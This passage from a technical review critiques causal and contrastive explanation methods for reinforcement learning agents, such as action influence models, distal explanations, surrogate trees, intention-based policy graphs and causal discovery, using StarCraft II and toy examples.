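Some invented numbers show what happens if one follows the definition instead. Suppose that the barracks equation gives 3 barracks for 12 workers, and that the equation for army size is

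Aₙ = 2 + 10S + 5B.

With one depot and two barracks, this gives the current 22 units. With a third barracks, it gives 2 + 10 + 15 = 27. Under the definition, the program would contrast 22 with 27, which looks like a reason to build the barracks. But this compares the present with the future under B (the barracks), and to explain the choice, the program also has to simulate the future under A (the depot). Three depots and two barracks give 2 + 30 + 10 = 42 units, and "42 rather than 27" is a good reason to prefer the depot.

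### What "optimal" means

Madumal and colleagues describe the counterfactual instantiation as the "optimal" conditions, according to the action influence model, under which the agent would select B. But a regression learns the agent's average level of a variable, not the best one. If the agent had one depot in half of its records with 12 workers and five depots in the other half, the regression could return three, which appears in none of those records and might be a poor choice in the game.

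The average is close to the best value only if the agent plays close to optimally and most of the records come from such play. But the records were collected during training, and clumsy early games can count as much as skilled late ones, so "usual" would be a more accurate word than "optimal".

The word "optimal" matters because users may take it as a fact about the game. In a preliminary study for *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 people wrote their own explanations of the agent's behaviour, and one wrote that "The optimal number of supply depots is 2." A third of the participants had seen causal explanations, but the paper does not report whether this person was one of them. The paper takes its counterfactual values from a decision tree instead of the regressions, but its sample answer still refers to an "optimal number" of allied units.

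### Shared chains, near-ties and impossible actions

In the StarCraft II graph, every chain ends in the same two reward variables, so any two actions share at least part of their chains. The chains for depots and barracks differ only in their first variable. Miller's condition would remove the shared goal from the answer. In one of his planning examples, a planner picks different actions in two situations with the same goal, and the explanation omits the goal even though the listener doesn't know it. Madumal and colleagues add the reward variables to every contrastive explanation, whether or not they differ, so the second half of the sentence about destroyed units and buildings would be equally true of the action the agent rejected. That half doesn't help answer "why this rather than that?", though it may help a beginner who doesn't know the aim of the game.

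The overlap is greatest between training marines and attacking, because every variable on the chain for attacking is also on the chain for training. Suppose the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it didn't attack. In simulation, attacking might raise the number of destroyed units from 10 to 14, while training a marine destroys nothing immediately. The reason to train is that a later attack with a larger army will achieve more, but the graph doesn't represent time, so the arrow from army size to destroyed units is the same whether the attack comes now or in two minutes.

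The difference condition also has no threshold, so it counts nearly equal values as different. This isn't a problem in the insect example, where the values are whole numbers and a bee either has a stinger or doesn't. But regressions return values such as 22.3, which almost never equal the current value exactly, so the condition removes almost no variables. The preprint's rule for choosing among several explanations is to take the one with the largest total difference between current and "optimal" values, on the grounds that it will surprise the listener most. The rule does not check whether that difference is large enough to matter.

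The template adds to the problem by calling the chosen action "more desirable" however small the margin. If the agent's value estimates were 7.30 for a depot and 7.29 for barracks, the accurate answer would be that the two were almost equal. A model-free agent that learns Q-values already has these estimates, so a program could check them before contrasting the two actions.

The alternative a user asks about may also have been impossible. Suppose the agent has one depot and no barracks, and a user asks, "Why not train marines?" The invented equation above gives 2 + 10 + 0 = 12 units, even though there are no barracks to train them. The training data could not have corrected this error, because they contain no case of training marines without barracks. The template would then produce the answer that building barracks is more desirable than training marines, when the agent could not have trained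 marines.

Miller's account handles this better. If no situation in the model could produce the foil, the account finds no contrast, and Miller argues that the explanation should say the foil is infeasible. Training marines is possible in other situations, so here the answer would be the missing precondition, which is that the agent needs at least one barracks and has none. Miller's planning example includes almost the same case, in which the planner takes one action only to make another possible. Stating that precondition is enough to explain the first action, and a listener who already knows the rules needs no explanation. The action influence graph contains an arrow from barracks to army size, but the regression treats zero barracks as a low number rather than as a barrier. Checking which actions the game currently allows before running the simulation would solve the problem.

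### Pearl's three-step counterfactual

Judea Pearl's standard method for computing a counterfactual begins with a step that the counterfactual instantiation lacks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the three steps as follows:

1. **Abduction:** use what happened to infer the values of the hidden exogenous variables.
2. **Action:** intervene to set the variable in question to its alternative value.
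3. **Prediction:** solve the equations again, keeping the hidden values from the first step.

The calculation for the sick sailor began at the second step, with the exogenous values already known. To infer such a value for one person's heart health, *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) subtracts the effects of the measured factors from the person's actual health and uses the remainder as the value.

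Madumal and colleagues' procedure corresponds to the second and third steps. It uses the observed state but doesn't infer anything hidden from it. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that without abduction the procedure answers an interventional question. Its answer therefore suits an open "what if" question about the average result of action B in a state like this one, but not one asked in hindsight.

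For example, suppose that the number of enemy units destroyed over the next few minutes is 10 + U if the agent attacks at once and 8 + U if it builds a depot first. U depends on the enemy's hidden defences and is equally likely to be +4 (weak defences) or −4 (strong defences). The agent attacks and destroys 6 units. Would it have done better to build the depot first?

Since 6 = 10 + U, U is −4, which means the defences were strong. They would have been just as strong if the agent had built the depot, so it would have destroyed 8 − 4 = 4 units. Attacking at once was the better choice because it destroyed 6. Without the first step of working out U, U takes its average value of 0 and the depot gets a score of 8, which makes it look better than attacking.

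| Comparison | Attack at once | Depot first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average against average | 10 | 8 | Attack |
| Actual result against average | 6 | 8 | Depot |
| Pearl's three steps | 6 | 4 | Attack |

The comparison in the second row attributes the effects of bad luck to the decision. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that the three-step method avoids this because the real and imagined runs share the same "luck", so only the action can account for a difference between them. The printed definition of a contrastive explanation makes the kind of comparison in the second row, since it takes the values for A from the actual state and those for B from the regressions. If an agent had just lost half its army to an ambush, it would have far fewer units than the equations predict, and the explanation could present the shortfall as a difference between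 the two actions.

Leaving out abduction does no harm in some cases. If the environment is deterministic and the equations include every relevant cause, there is nothing hidden to infer. If the question is open, there is no outcome yet from which to infer the luck, so comparing averages is the right approach, as in the first row. (Earlier events can still hold clues. For example, an enemy that has just beaten off an attack easily probably has strong defences.) The omission is also harmless when luck adds the same amount, U, to both outcomes and the program simulates both actions, because U then cancels: (10 + U) − (8 + U) = 2.

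The cancellation fails if luck affects the two actions differently. Suppose building the depot first gives the agent time to scout, so that it destroys 8 units however strong the defences are. Against strong defences, building the depot then destroys more units than attacking (8 rather than 6), even though attacking destroys more on average (10 rather than 8). Simulating both actions without abduction would give the wrong answer about this particular game.

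Adding the missing step would not be easy, because the answer depends on how the hidden variables enter the equations, as the textbook also warns. For example, an agent might win half its games after action A and half after action B. In one possible model, a hidden coin flip decides each game regardless of the action. In another, heads means that A wins and B loses, and tails means the reverse. Both models predict a 50 per cent chance of winning for each action, so no amount of play, and no regression fitted to the agent's records, can show which model is right. Yet after a win with A, the first model implies that B would also have won, and the second that B would have lost. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) uses abduction to train a reinforcement learning agent on alternative versions of its past experience, but it needs causal mechanisms, given or learned, that include the hidden variables.

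Users can also ask a contrastive question about two events that both happened, such as "Why did you build a depot this time, but barracks last time?" Miller calls such questions congruent and observes that few researchers in explainable artificial intelligence consider them. To answer one, a program could compare two recorded states without simulating anything. It would still have to work out which differences between them affected the agent's choice, and an action influence model contains no equation for that choice.

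## Explaining the agent's choice rather than the environment

An action influence model has no equation for the agent's choice, so the program can give a good reason for building a depot even if that reason played no part in the choice. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, written by the method's inventors, acknowledges that the equations model the environment rather than the policy, so the explanations show "why an action would be a good idea" and not why the agent chose it.

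When an agent is well trained, an explanation of how its environment works usually also explains its choices, because training favours actions that lead to reward. Facts about a game may also be enough for someone who mainly wants to learn it. But a developer looking for faults in an agent, or a person deciding whether to rely on it in a new situation, needs to know what its choices depend on.

### The right action for the wrong reason

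*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot whose behaviour shows the difference between explaining an agent's choice and explaining its environment. The robot crosses a grid with four possible goals, each with its own reward, and breaks down if it goes too long without a repair. It loses 10 points for a breakdown and 1 for an ordinary step.

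Nashed and colleagues try two settings for repairs. In the first, the robot loses a point for a repair, as it does for any other step, and in the second it earns 2 points. From the same square, with the same time left before a breakdown, the robot goes left under both settings. Under the first, the 80-point reward for goal 1 is one of the causes of the move. Under the second, the robot goes to a service point, repairs itself repeatedly, and never visits goal 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, earning 2 points at every step forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200, twice the highest reward for any goal.

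A causal model of the environment gives a misleading reason for the robot's visit to the service point. According to the model, repairs prevent breakdowns, and a working robot can reach its goal. This is true, and one repair might well be sensible, but anyone who accepts it as the robot's reason will wrongly expect the robot to move on afterwards. A person who knew about the 2 points for repairs could add them to the graph as a second reward variable. The explanation would then include both the goals and the repair points, without showing which of them accounts for the robot's behaviour.

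### How people explained the agent

Before designing a remedy, the inventors of action influence models studied how people explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports the study, which had 30 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them watched agents play StarCraft II. Ten got no explanations, ten got explanations based on states and actions, and ten got causal explanations from an action influence model. They then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and wrote their own explanation in a text box. Each person did this eight times, producing 240 explanations in total. The researchers excluded six other people who wrote gibberish or very short answers, or who answered too quickly.

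The researchers analysed the explanations by thematic coding, labelling each passage with the ideas it contained and counting the labels. The most common labels were for the agent's actions and features of the state. The third most common was "temporal", which the paper links to future actions. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers to attack. Causal language appeared in all three groups, including the one that had seen no explanations.

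Denis Hilton and other psychologists call this kind of sequence an opportunity chain: A enables B, and B causes C. In the paper's example, water from a storm makes it possible for ice to form, and the next day somebody slips on the ice. In StarCraft II, barracks make it possible to train marines. The paper calls the later action that the current one makes possible the distal action. (Psychologists normally use "distal" for a remote cause in the past, whereas here it refers to something still to come.)

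The study supports distal actions less strongly than the paper suggests. According to the introduction, the explanations "predominantly" mentioned a future action, but the temporal label ranks third in the paper's own count. The label also covers more than future actions, since one printed example, about training marines "right away", concerns speed. More seriously, participants had just predicted the agent's next action when they wrote their explanations, so they already had future actions in mind. People readily mentioned later actions in that situation, but they might mention them less if simply asked "why?"

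### A small tree that imitates the policy

To address this problem, the distal explanation model keeps the hand-drawn causal graph but replaces the structural equations with a surrogate policy. It also adds a neural network that predicts the distal action.

The surrogate policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state variables that ends in a predicted action. The program trains it on stored records of states and the actions the agent took in them. An unrestricted tree can have so many tests that its explanations would overwhelm a listener, so the researchers cap the number of end points, or leaves, at the number of actions. The StarCraft II agent has four actions, so its tree has at most four leaves and three tests. The tree predicts that the agent will build a supply depot when it has five soldiers or fewer and more than two barracks.

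This limit makes the tree easy to read, but it also makes it hard to describe an agent that takes the same action in different circumstances. If every action has a leaf, each action has exactly one set of conditions. If an agent builds depots both early in the game and after heavy losses, the tree would need two leaves for depots, and some other action would have none.

The researchers tested the tree on task prediction in the same six domains as the older model. The table gives the accuracy of both, using the best of the three regression methods for the older model.

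| Domain | Older model, best version | Tree with limited leaves | Unrestricted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small tree beats the older model in every domain, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar but by less than 1 in LunarLander. It does about as well as the unrestricted tree in most domains and much better in StarCraft II, probably because the unrestricted tree overfits its training data there.

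The tree has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to predict the agent's action, which is what the test measures. The structural equations are trained to predict quantities such as army size, and a crude rule then turns those predictions into a guess about the action. The tree's higher accuracy shows that it imitates the agent better, which is what the researchers wanted, but doesn't show whether it gives better reasons for the agent's actions.

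### Filtering the reasons through the causal graph

The researchers explain an action with the variables that are tested on the path to its leaf and also lie on its causal chain, plus the reward variables at the end of that chain. They leave out the other variables on the path because they worry that these may be causally irrelevant to the action.

For "Why did you build a supply depot?", the tests on the path concern army size and the number of barracks. The causal chain runs from depots to army size to destroyed units and buildings. Army size is the only tested variable on the chain, so the answer is that the agent has four soldiers and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. (The paper's running text names barracks as the variable that survives, but the printed answer cites army size, which is what the definition gives.)

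The filter undoes part of the remedy because it keeps only variables in the causal chain, which are those the action goes on to change, and so can remove variables that influenced the decision. According to the tree, an agent with a small army and three barracks builds a depot, but with two barracks it would build another barracks. The number of barracks therefore passes the but-for test as a cause of the choice, but the filter removes it.

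In the StarCraft II graph, no action's causal chain includes the number of workers, the enemy's location, or the army's health and location, so the filter would remove these variables even if the agent's decisions depended only on them. But participants in the 30-person study mentioned the army's health when they explained why the agent would keep attacking. The causal chain for an attack contains only the reward variables, so the definition, taken literally, removes every test from the answer to "Why did you attack?", including any test of whether the army was large enough.

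The filter is most harmful when an agent relies on something it should ignore. If an agent attacks because it has many workers, for example, a developer would want to know, since the agent may have learned that link by accident in training. The filter discards such reasons as irrelevant and leaves a more sensible-looking explanation.

### Moving a decision boundary

For "why not" questions, the program changes the state until the tree predicts the action that the user asked about. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program goes through the tests on the path to the depot leaf, starting with the one nearest the leaf, which is whether there are more than 2 barracks. It sets the number of barracks to 1.99, just 0.01 past the boundary, and the tree now predicts building barracks. The number of barracks is also on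 the causal chain for that action, so the filter keeps it, and the answer contrasts the actual value of 3 with 1.99.

A step of 0.01 makes sense for a continuous quantity such as speed. But a player can't have 1.99 barracks, so here the program should try only whole numbers. Two barracks fail the test "more than 2", so the explanation should say that the tree would have predicted barracks if there had been two or fewer. A template that rounded 1.99 down to 1 would give the user the wrong threshold.

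Apart from the decimals, this answers a question about the agent's choice better than the older method does. The older method simulates how barracks would have affected the army, while the tree shows what would have to differ for the agent to choose barracks. Changing the cited value is also guaranteed to change the tree's prediction, which the older method could not guarantee. However, the agent itself might still build a depot even if it had two barracks.

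Changing one variable at a time can also produce states that never occur. If the program cuts the army to zero but leaves its average health unchanged, the tree will still return an action, even though its training data contained no such state.

The paper's sample answer shows how wording can make a counterfactual inaccurate. The agent trains a marine when it has 10 soldiers, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program finds a counterfactual value of 5, but the printed answer is that the army is below "the optimal number 18". The description of the method doesn't explain where 18 comes from, and 5 is the army size at which the tree's prediction changes, not an optimum. An accurate answer would be that the agent would probably have built barracks if it had had five soldiers or fewer.

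### Predicting the distal action

A small recurrent neural network, which processes sequences one step at a time, uses the agent's earlier states and actions to predict the distal action, meaning a later action, and its expected reward. If that action is in the current action's causal chain, the program adds it to the answer. In the marine example, the older model's answer is that the agent trains marines to have more soldiers and destroy more of the enemy. The new answer adds that training a marine will "enable the action attack".

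The researchers train the network to predict the agent's next action on the causal chain, but that action may not depend on the current one. An agent without barracks must build them before it can train marines, whereas an agent with 10 soldiers can already attack without training an eleventh. Comparing the actions the game allows before and after the current action would distinguish these cases. The paper calls the prediction an approximation and notes that a system with a model of the environment could get these preconditions from the model. It doesn't report the network's accuracy separately, although the 90-person study tested the complete method.

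Correctly predicting an agent's later action would not show that this action was part of its reason for the earlier one. A model-free agent may train a marine because similar situations have led to reward, without representing the coming attack. Bush and colleagues found real plans in their Sokoban agent, but they had to look inside its network to find them.

### What agreement with behaviour leaves open

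The paper treats task prediction as a measure of the surrogate policy's fidelity, meaning how well the policy agrees with what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues also assess the fidelity of CausalXRL's explanations. Fidelity matters because a surrogate that often predicts the wrong action cannot be relied on to explain the agent's choices. But a surrogate can predict nearly every action correctly and still give the wrong reasons.

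Suppose an agent attacks whenever it has at least 16 workers, regardless of the size of its army. In ordinary games it reaches 16 workers at about the time it trains its sixth soldier, so a tree with the rule "attack with more than five soldiers" might agree with the agent 97 per cent of the time. If an ambush then kills all but two of the soldiers and none of the workers, the agent will keep attacking, while the tree predicts that it will stop to rebuild. The explanation "it attacked because it had enough soldiers" was also wrong in the ordinary games, but the tree's high accuracy there hid the error.

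Counterfactual answers are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because they describe states that did not occur, some of which rarely appear in the data used to measure fidelity. A fairer test would place the agent in situations where the numbers of workers and soldiers do not rise and fall together, and record what it does. This requires access to the agent or a simulator, but not to the agent's internal workings.

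Even perfect agreement with the agent's actions in every possible state would not show how the agent chooses them. Two programs can make the same move in every state, one by looking it up in a table and the other by searching several moves ahead. "It moved there to prepare an attack" could be literally true of the program that searches but false of the one that uses a table. Because the two behave identically, an explanation of the agent's computation has to draw on the computation itself.

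### Modelling the decision itself

The repair robot comes from a framework that explains the agent's choice more directly. It builds a structural causal model of the calculation that produces the policy, and treats the agent's action as an effect with its own causes. In a shorter publication under the same title, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) point out that action influence models can explain actions only in terms of state variables and rewards, while their framework can also use transition probabilities and the values of future states.

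The framework uses two causal models. In the simpler one, the state variables determine the state, and the state and a fixed policy determine the action. This model covers questions such as "Would the robot have gone left if it had been on a different square?" The other model contains the equations that a planner solves to find the best policy, in which rewards and transition probabilities determine the value of each state, and the values determine the action. The discount factor is exogenous, because people are unlikely to want it as an explanation.

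The program searches for causes by finding variables whose values make a difference to the action, if necessary after changing other variables first. It also gives each cause a responsibility score, which in the basic definition is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that have to change first. For example, if lightning and a dropped match were each enough to start a forest fire, removing one makes no difference unless the other is removed first, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The program averages over many possible changes, so its scores can also take other values.

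When repairs cost a point, the robot's move to the left has several different explanations, depending on which part of the decision one asks about. These are the causes that Nashed and colleagues report:

| Part of the decision | Causes of going left, with responsibility scores |
|---|---|
| Rewards | The reward for goal 3 (0.55) and for goal 1 (0.30) |
| Transition probabilities | Where a move right is likely to end (0.66) and where a move left is likely to end (0.56) |
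| Future states | States on the way to goal 1 |

Going left is more likely to take the robot to goal 2 than to goal 1, but goal 1 contributes most to the value of the move. An explanation based on the most likely outcome would therefore give the wrong goal as the robot's reason.

When repairs earn 2 points, the program lists only the reward for goal 3 as a cause. Nashed and colleagues present this as an example of their method revealing a badly chosen objective, because goal 1 has dropped off the list. The clue is subtle, since the repair reward itself isn't listed and changing it back to −1 would not alter this move; the robot goes left either way. A developer who asked about a single move would need to know the system well to notice the problem. Asking why the robot keeps repairing itself would lead to it more directly.

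The larger limitation is that the framework requires knowing how the agent makes its decision. For a planner, the rewards, transition probabilities and values are all available, and the framework can be exact if the planner looks a limited number of steps ahead. The StarCraft II agent has no transition probabilities to inspect. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, acknowledge that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning do not explicitly represent rewards, transitions or values. This is slightly too strong for values, because a network that learns Q-values produces estimates of them. But applying the planner's equations to a model-free agent would still describe a calculation that the agent never performed.

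The simpler causal model still works for such agents. A program can change one or more state variables at a time, feed each altered state to the trained network and check whether the action changes. Unlike a surrogate tree, this procedure queries the agent itself, so it would identify the agent that attacks because of its workers. An exact search soon requires too much computation as the number of variables grows, but Nashed and colleagues show that a version based on random sampling remains fast and accurate.

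Even with direct access to the policy, the reasons given for an agent's choice depend on how one defines a cause. Nashed and colleagues compared two definitions of responsibility with Shapley values, a common way of dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs. They used 60 random states in each of four environments, including Taxi and LunarLander. On average, the lists of top causes differed by about 10 to 20 per cent.

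Another way to relax the requirements is to drop the fixed causal structure. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) samples many alternative versions of events and uses them to rank the main causes of an agent's decision. The system needs a probabilistic model that can predict future states, which a model-free agent doesn't supply, so someone would have to build one.

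Nashed and his co-authors showed 189 participants clips of a simulated car on a motorway and asked them to rank seven explanations of each manoeuvre. For each type of information, participants preferred the causal explanation to one from an existing method. But they also preferred an existing method's explanations that cited the current state to causal explanations that cited rewards or transition probabilities, so the type of information mattered too. In the published example, the existing method's explanation cites only the lane the car was in, while the causal one adds the time to a collision and the empty lane alongside, so participants may simply have liked the extra detail. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the car's behaviour.

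### Explaining agents by their intentions

People usually explain each other's actions by citing intentions. A cook who puts a pot on the hob will say "I'm making pasta" rather than "the pot was full and the hob was free". In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) try to explain agents' actions this way when the policy and reward function are unknown, using only recordings of what the agent did.

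The method simplifies each recorded state to a list of true-or-false facts, such as "holding an onion" or "facing the pot". It then counts how often the agent takes each action in each simplified state and how often each next state follows. The result is a policy graph, with states as nodes and the observed probabilities on the links between them.

An observer then proposes desires that the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of states and an action to perform in them, such as serving soup whenever the agent is at the counter with soup in its hands. The strength of the agent's intention in a given state is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from there. The user also sets a commitment threshold, say 0.7, below which the program won't attribute an intention. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

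The proposed desires can turn out to be wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. In one kitchen, an agent often added onions to the pot but never served soup when it had the chance, which ruled out a desire to serve. Another agent in the same kitchen never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires, and the method could not explain its behaviour.

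This approach would quickly reveal what the repair robot is doing if an observer proposed both reaching a goal and getting repaired as possible desires. The recordings would show that, at the service point, the robot almost always gets another repair and never goes on to goal 1. But somebody has to think of the right desire first. An observer who assumed that a working robot would not seek repairs for their own sake would find only that the robot did not appear to intend to reach its goal.

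Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, also criticizes the intention score for mixing what the agent tries to do with what the environment allows. The paper proposes a second quantity, the potential intention, which is the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. Suppose one cook heads for the counter with its soup 80 per cent of the time and a colleague blocks its way on 10 per cent of those trips. If we ignore second attempts, its intention score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Another cook always heads for the counter but is blocked 28 per cent of the time, so its score is also 0.72. Their potential intentions are 0.9 and 0.72 respectively, which shows that only the first cook passes up chances to serve.

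Another problem is that the formula has no time limit, although Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an intention as something the agent should fulfil soon. An agent that acts at random in a kitchen forever will almost certainly serve a soup eventually, so its score should approach 1. In practice the algorithm ignores very small probabilities, which lowers the score, but discounting later outcomes, as reinforcement learning does, would be safer.

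Most methods of this kind also assume that an agent pursues one goal at a time or several independent ones. Montese gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in, and brakes hard. "It intended to avoid a collision" explains the braking, but not why the car gave up the lane change. Montese is therefore working on ways to infer an agent's priorities from its behaviour. The explanation could then be that the car intended both to change lanes and to avoid a collision, and put safety first once the other vehicle appeared.

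## Where the causal graph comes from

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their method that a person has to supply the causal graph before learning starts. The method builds every answer by following the arrows in that graph, so a mistake in the graph carries over into the explanation.

If the person drawing the StarCraft II graph forgot the arrow from supply depots to army size, depots would have no outgoing arrows. The method treats every such variable as a reward variable, so the explanation would be that the agent builds depots for their own sake. If the graph had a false arrow straight from depots to destroyed buildings, the explanation would be that depots destroy enemy buildings. Missing causes also distort the fitted equations, and therefore the "why not" answers, because a regression attributes the effect of a missing cause to any remaining variable that is correlated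 with it.

The published graph for StarCraft II has no arrow from supply depots to barracks, even though a player needs at least one depot before building barracks. A user who asks why the agent built its first depot will therefore be told about the size of the army, not that the depot makes barracks possible. This gap occurred in a graph with only nine variables, for a game with well-known rules, so gaps are probably more common in less familiar settings. Causal discovery, or inferring the graph from data, could fill such gaps or at least reveal them.

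### Testing each possible link

Yu and colleagues apply causal discovery to records of an agent's behaviour. Each record contains the current state, the action, the next state and sometimes an outcome such as a crash. The current state variables and the action are the possible causes, and the next state variables and outcomes are the possible effects. Because causes come before their effects, the direction of every arrow in the graph is already known, and the program only has to find which arrows exist.

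Yu and colleagues use Build-Marine as one of their test cases. In this small StarCraft II game, the player has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible and earns one point for each. The game's interface provides hundreds of variables, too many for the method, so they kept six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the time. At each step the agent chooses which kind of unit or building to make, if any.

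Correlation is not enough to establish an arrow. In Build-Marine the number of depots rises with the game time, but only because the agent keeps building them. Yu and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule, in which uᵢ is one of the inputs, vⱼ is one of the outputs, u₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except uᵢ, and PA(vⱼ) is the set of direct causes of vⱼ:

uᵢ ∈ PA(vⱼ) ⇔ uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent given u₋ᵢ.

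If the agent has four depots and builds another, it will have five, whether the clock shows three minutes or ten. Once you know the current number of depots and the action, the time doesn't help you predict the next number, so the graph has no arrow from time to depots.

The program has to hold the other inputs fixed because the agent's policy creates misleading correlations. If an agent trains marines only late in the game, for example, time predicts the number of marines at the next step because it predicts the action. Among records with the same action and the same values for every other input, time no longer predicts the number of marines. Even an agent that acts at random produces misleading correlations, since two variables in the current state can share an earlier cause.

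Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds the correct graph under two assumptions. One is that the outputs vary independently once the inputs are fixed. A battle could break this assumption, since a single lucky shot can destroy an enemy unit and save an allied one in the same step. The other is faithfulness, which means that two variables look unconnected in the data only if they really are. The theorem also implies that any agent policy that satisfies the assumptions leads to the same graph, although their own experiments show how this can go wrong.

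### From one graph to a chain for each action

The tests produce a single graph that covers all actions. To find out which arrows matter for a particular action, Yu and colleagues train a small neural network for each output variable. The network predicts the variable's next value and gives each of its direct causes in the current state an attention weight:

weight of cause i = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xₖ)),

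where xᵢ is a learned score for that cause under the given action, and the sum runs over all these causes. The action itself receives whatever weight is left. If two causes have scores of 2 and −1, their weights are 0.84 and 0.04, which leaves 0.11 for the action. With a threshold of 0.1, the program would keep the arrow from the first cause and drop the other.

The weights depend on the action but not the state, so each action always has the same graph. The weights are also an imperfect guide to importance. The network multiplies each weight by a separate learned quantity that represents what the cause contributes. A cause with a small weight can therefore still change the prediction if its contribution is large, and the threshold could remove it.

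To explain an action, the program then builds a causal chain that extends over several time steps:

1. It starts from the current state and the action in question.
2. It uses the causal model to predict the next state and the agent's policy to choose the next action, and repeats this for a set number of steps.
3. It draws a copy of every variable for each step, with the arrows that belong to the action taken at that step.
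4. It keeps the paths that lead from the starting state to a reward. At the first step, it ignores any variable that the choice of action cannot affect.

In one example from Build-Marine, the agent builds supply depots, which raises their number from 7 to 11 and reduces its money from 505 to 330. Over the next two steps, the number of barracks grows from 1 to 3 and then to 6. In the fourth step, the agent trains its first 6 marines, for a reward of 6. The chain includes the rule that barracks require a depot, which the hand-drawn graph omits.

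This improves on reading a path off a fixed graph. The later actions come from the agent's own policy, so two agents with different strategies can receive different explanations for the same action. Answers to "why not" questions also improve, because the program replaces the first action with the one the user asked about and lets the policy continue from there. It therefore compares two futures instead of comparing the present with a future. It also counts a variable as a difference if it appears on only one of the two chains, so it can mention depots when a user asks about barracks. Luck is still a problem, because the definition compares what actually happened with a simulation of the most likely alternative.

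### How much of the true graph the method recovers

Nobody has a complete causal graph of StarCraft II to check the results against, so Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state variables and four actions. They designed it to be misleading. For example, two of the variables rise steadily and so are strongly correlated, although neither affects the other. The full method recovered the true links with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.0 per cent for splitting the records by action and testing each set separately, and 90.0 per cent for using attention weights without any tests.

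The differences between these accuracy figures are more informative than the figures themselves. Five variables can each affect five variables under each of four actions, which gives 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 possible links. The environment's equations contain only 26 of them. If accuracy is the share of possible links classified correctly, a program that reported no links would score 74 per cent. On the same reading, the full method makes less than one error per 100 possible links, and attention alone makes 10.

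The second kind of error produces absurd explanations. When Yu and colleagues ran Build-Marine without the tests, the network gave time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots, and the resulting explanation was that building depots brings their number to 4 because the game time is 140.

The graph also depends on a threshold, η, for deciding when the evidence of dependence is strong enough to include a link. A smaller η makes the graph sparser, because every link found with a smaller threshold is also found with a larger one, as a proof in the paper's appendix shows. Predictions then become less accurate, or at best stay equally accurate, since each can draw on fewer causes. The main text first associates a smaller η with a sparser graph too, but contradicts this two sentences later by saying that decreasing η makes the graph denser.

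A statistical significance level behaves the same way, and if η is a significance level, the 0.15 used in Build-Marine is lenient. The six state variables and the action are seven possible causes for each of six outputs, which makes 42 possible links. If 30 of those links did not exist, four or five of them would be expected to appear by chance. The LunarLander explanations used a threshold of 0.05.

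Yu and colleagues showed that their method can recover causal links, but they did not test their explanations on users, so their results don't show whether the explanations help people understand an agent better.

### The missing link from workers to money

Experienced StarCraft II players know that more workers bring in more money, because workers collect the minerals that pay for everything else. But the graph that Yu and colleagues learned for Build-Marine has no arrow from workers to money. They attribute this to the agent not having explored building workers enough for the connection to show up in the data.

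If a user asked this program why the agent had built a worker, it would find no path through income to the marines. The user might conclude that workers are useless, even though the agent had hardly tried them. A developer could learn from the missing path that the agent has neglected part of the game.

The gap may even be accurate for this agent. Yu and colleagues trained it partly on experience simulated by the same causal model, and it could not learn from that experience that workers increase income. But this training also means the agent was not model-free. A model-free agent learns only from real experience, so its values could reflect the benefit of workers even if the tests had failed to detect it.

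Yu and colleagues explained an already trained agent in LunarLander, and the tests found no causes for whether the lander comes to rest. They conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. This does not follow, because a lander comes to rest at most once per flight, so the event is rare in the data even if the agent spends the whole flight trying to achieve it.

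### CausalXRL

Zhang and colleagues developed CausalXRL for games in which each player controls many units at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid, with workers, bases, barracks and three kinds of soldier (Light, Heavy and Ranged). A change in the number of enemy soldiers may result from dozens of simultaneous orders by both players, so it makes little sense to assign each arrow to one action, and CausalXRL leaves actions off the arrows. For MicroRTS, experts chose the variables, such as the number of units of each type on each side. An arrow means that the level of one variable affects how another will change.

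The program finds the arrows as follows:

1. It replays the agent's games and records the variables each time any of them changes.
2. For every ordered pair of variables, it trains a model to predict the change in the second variable from the level of the first, with the remaining variables and the time as further inputs.
3. It makes two predictions, one with the first variable at its average and one with it a standard deviation higher. The difference is the estimated effect.
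4. It keeps the arrow if the middle 95 per cent of the estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

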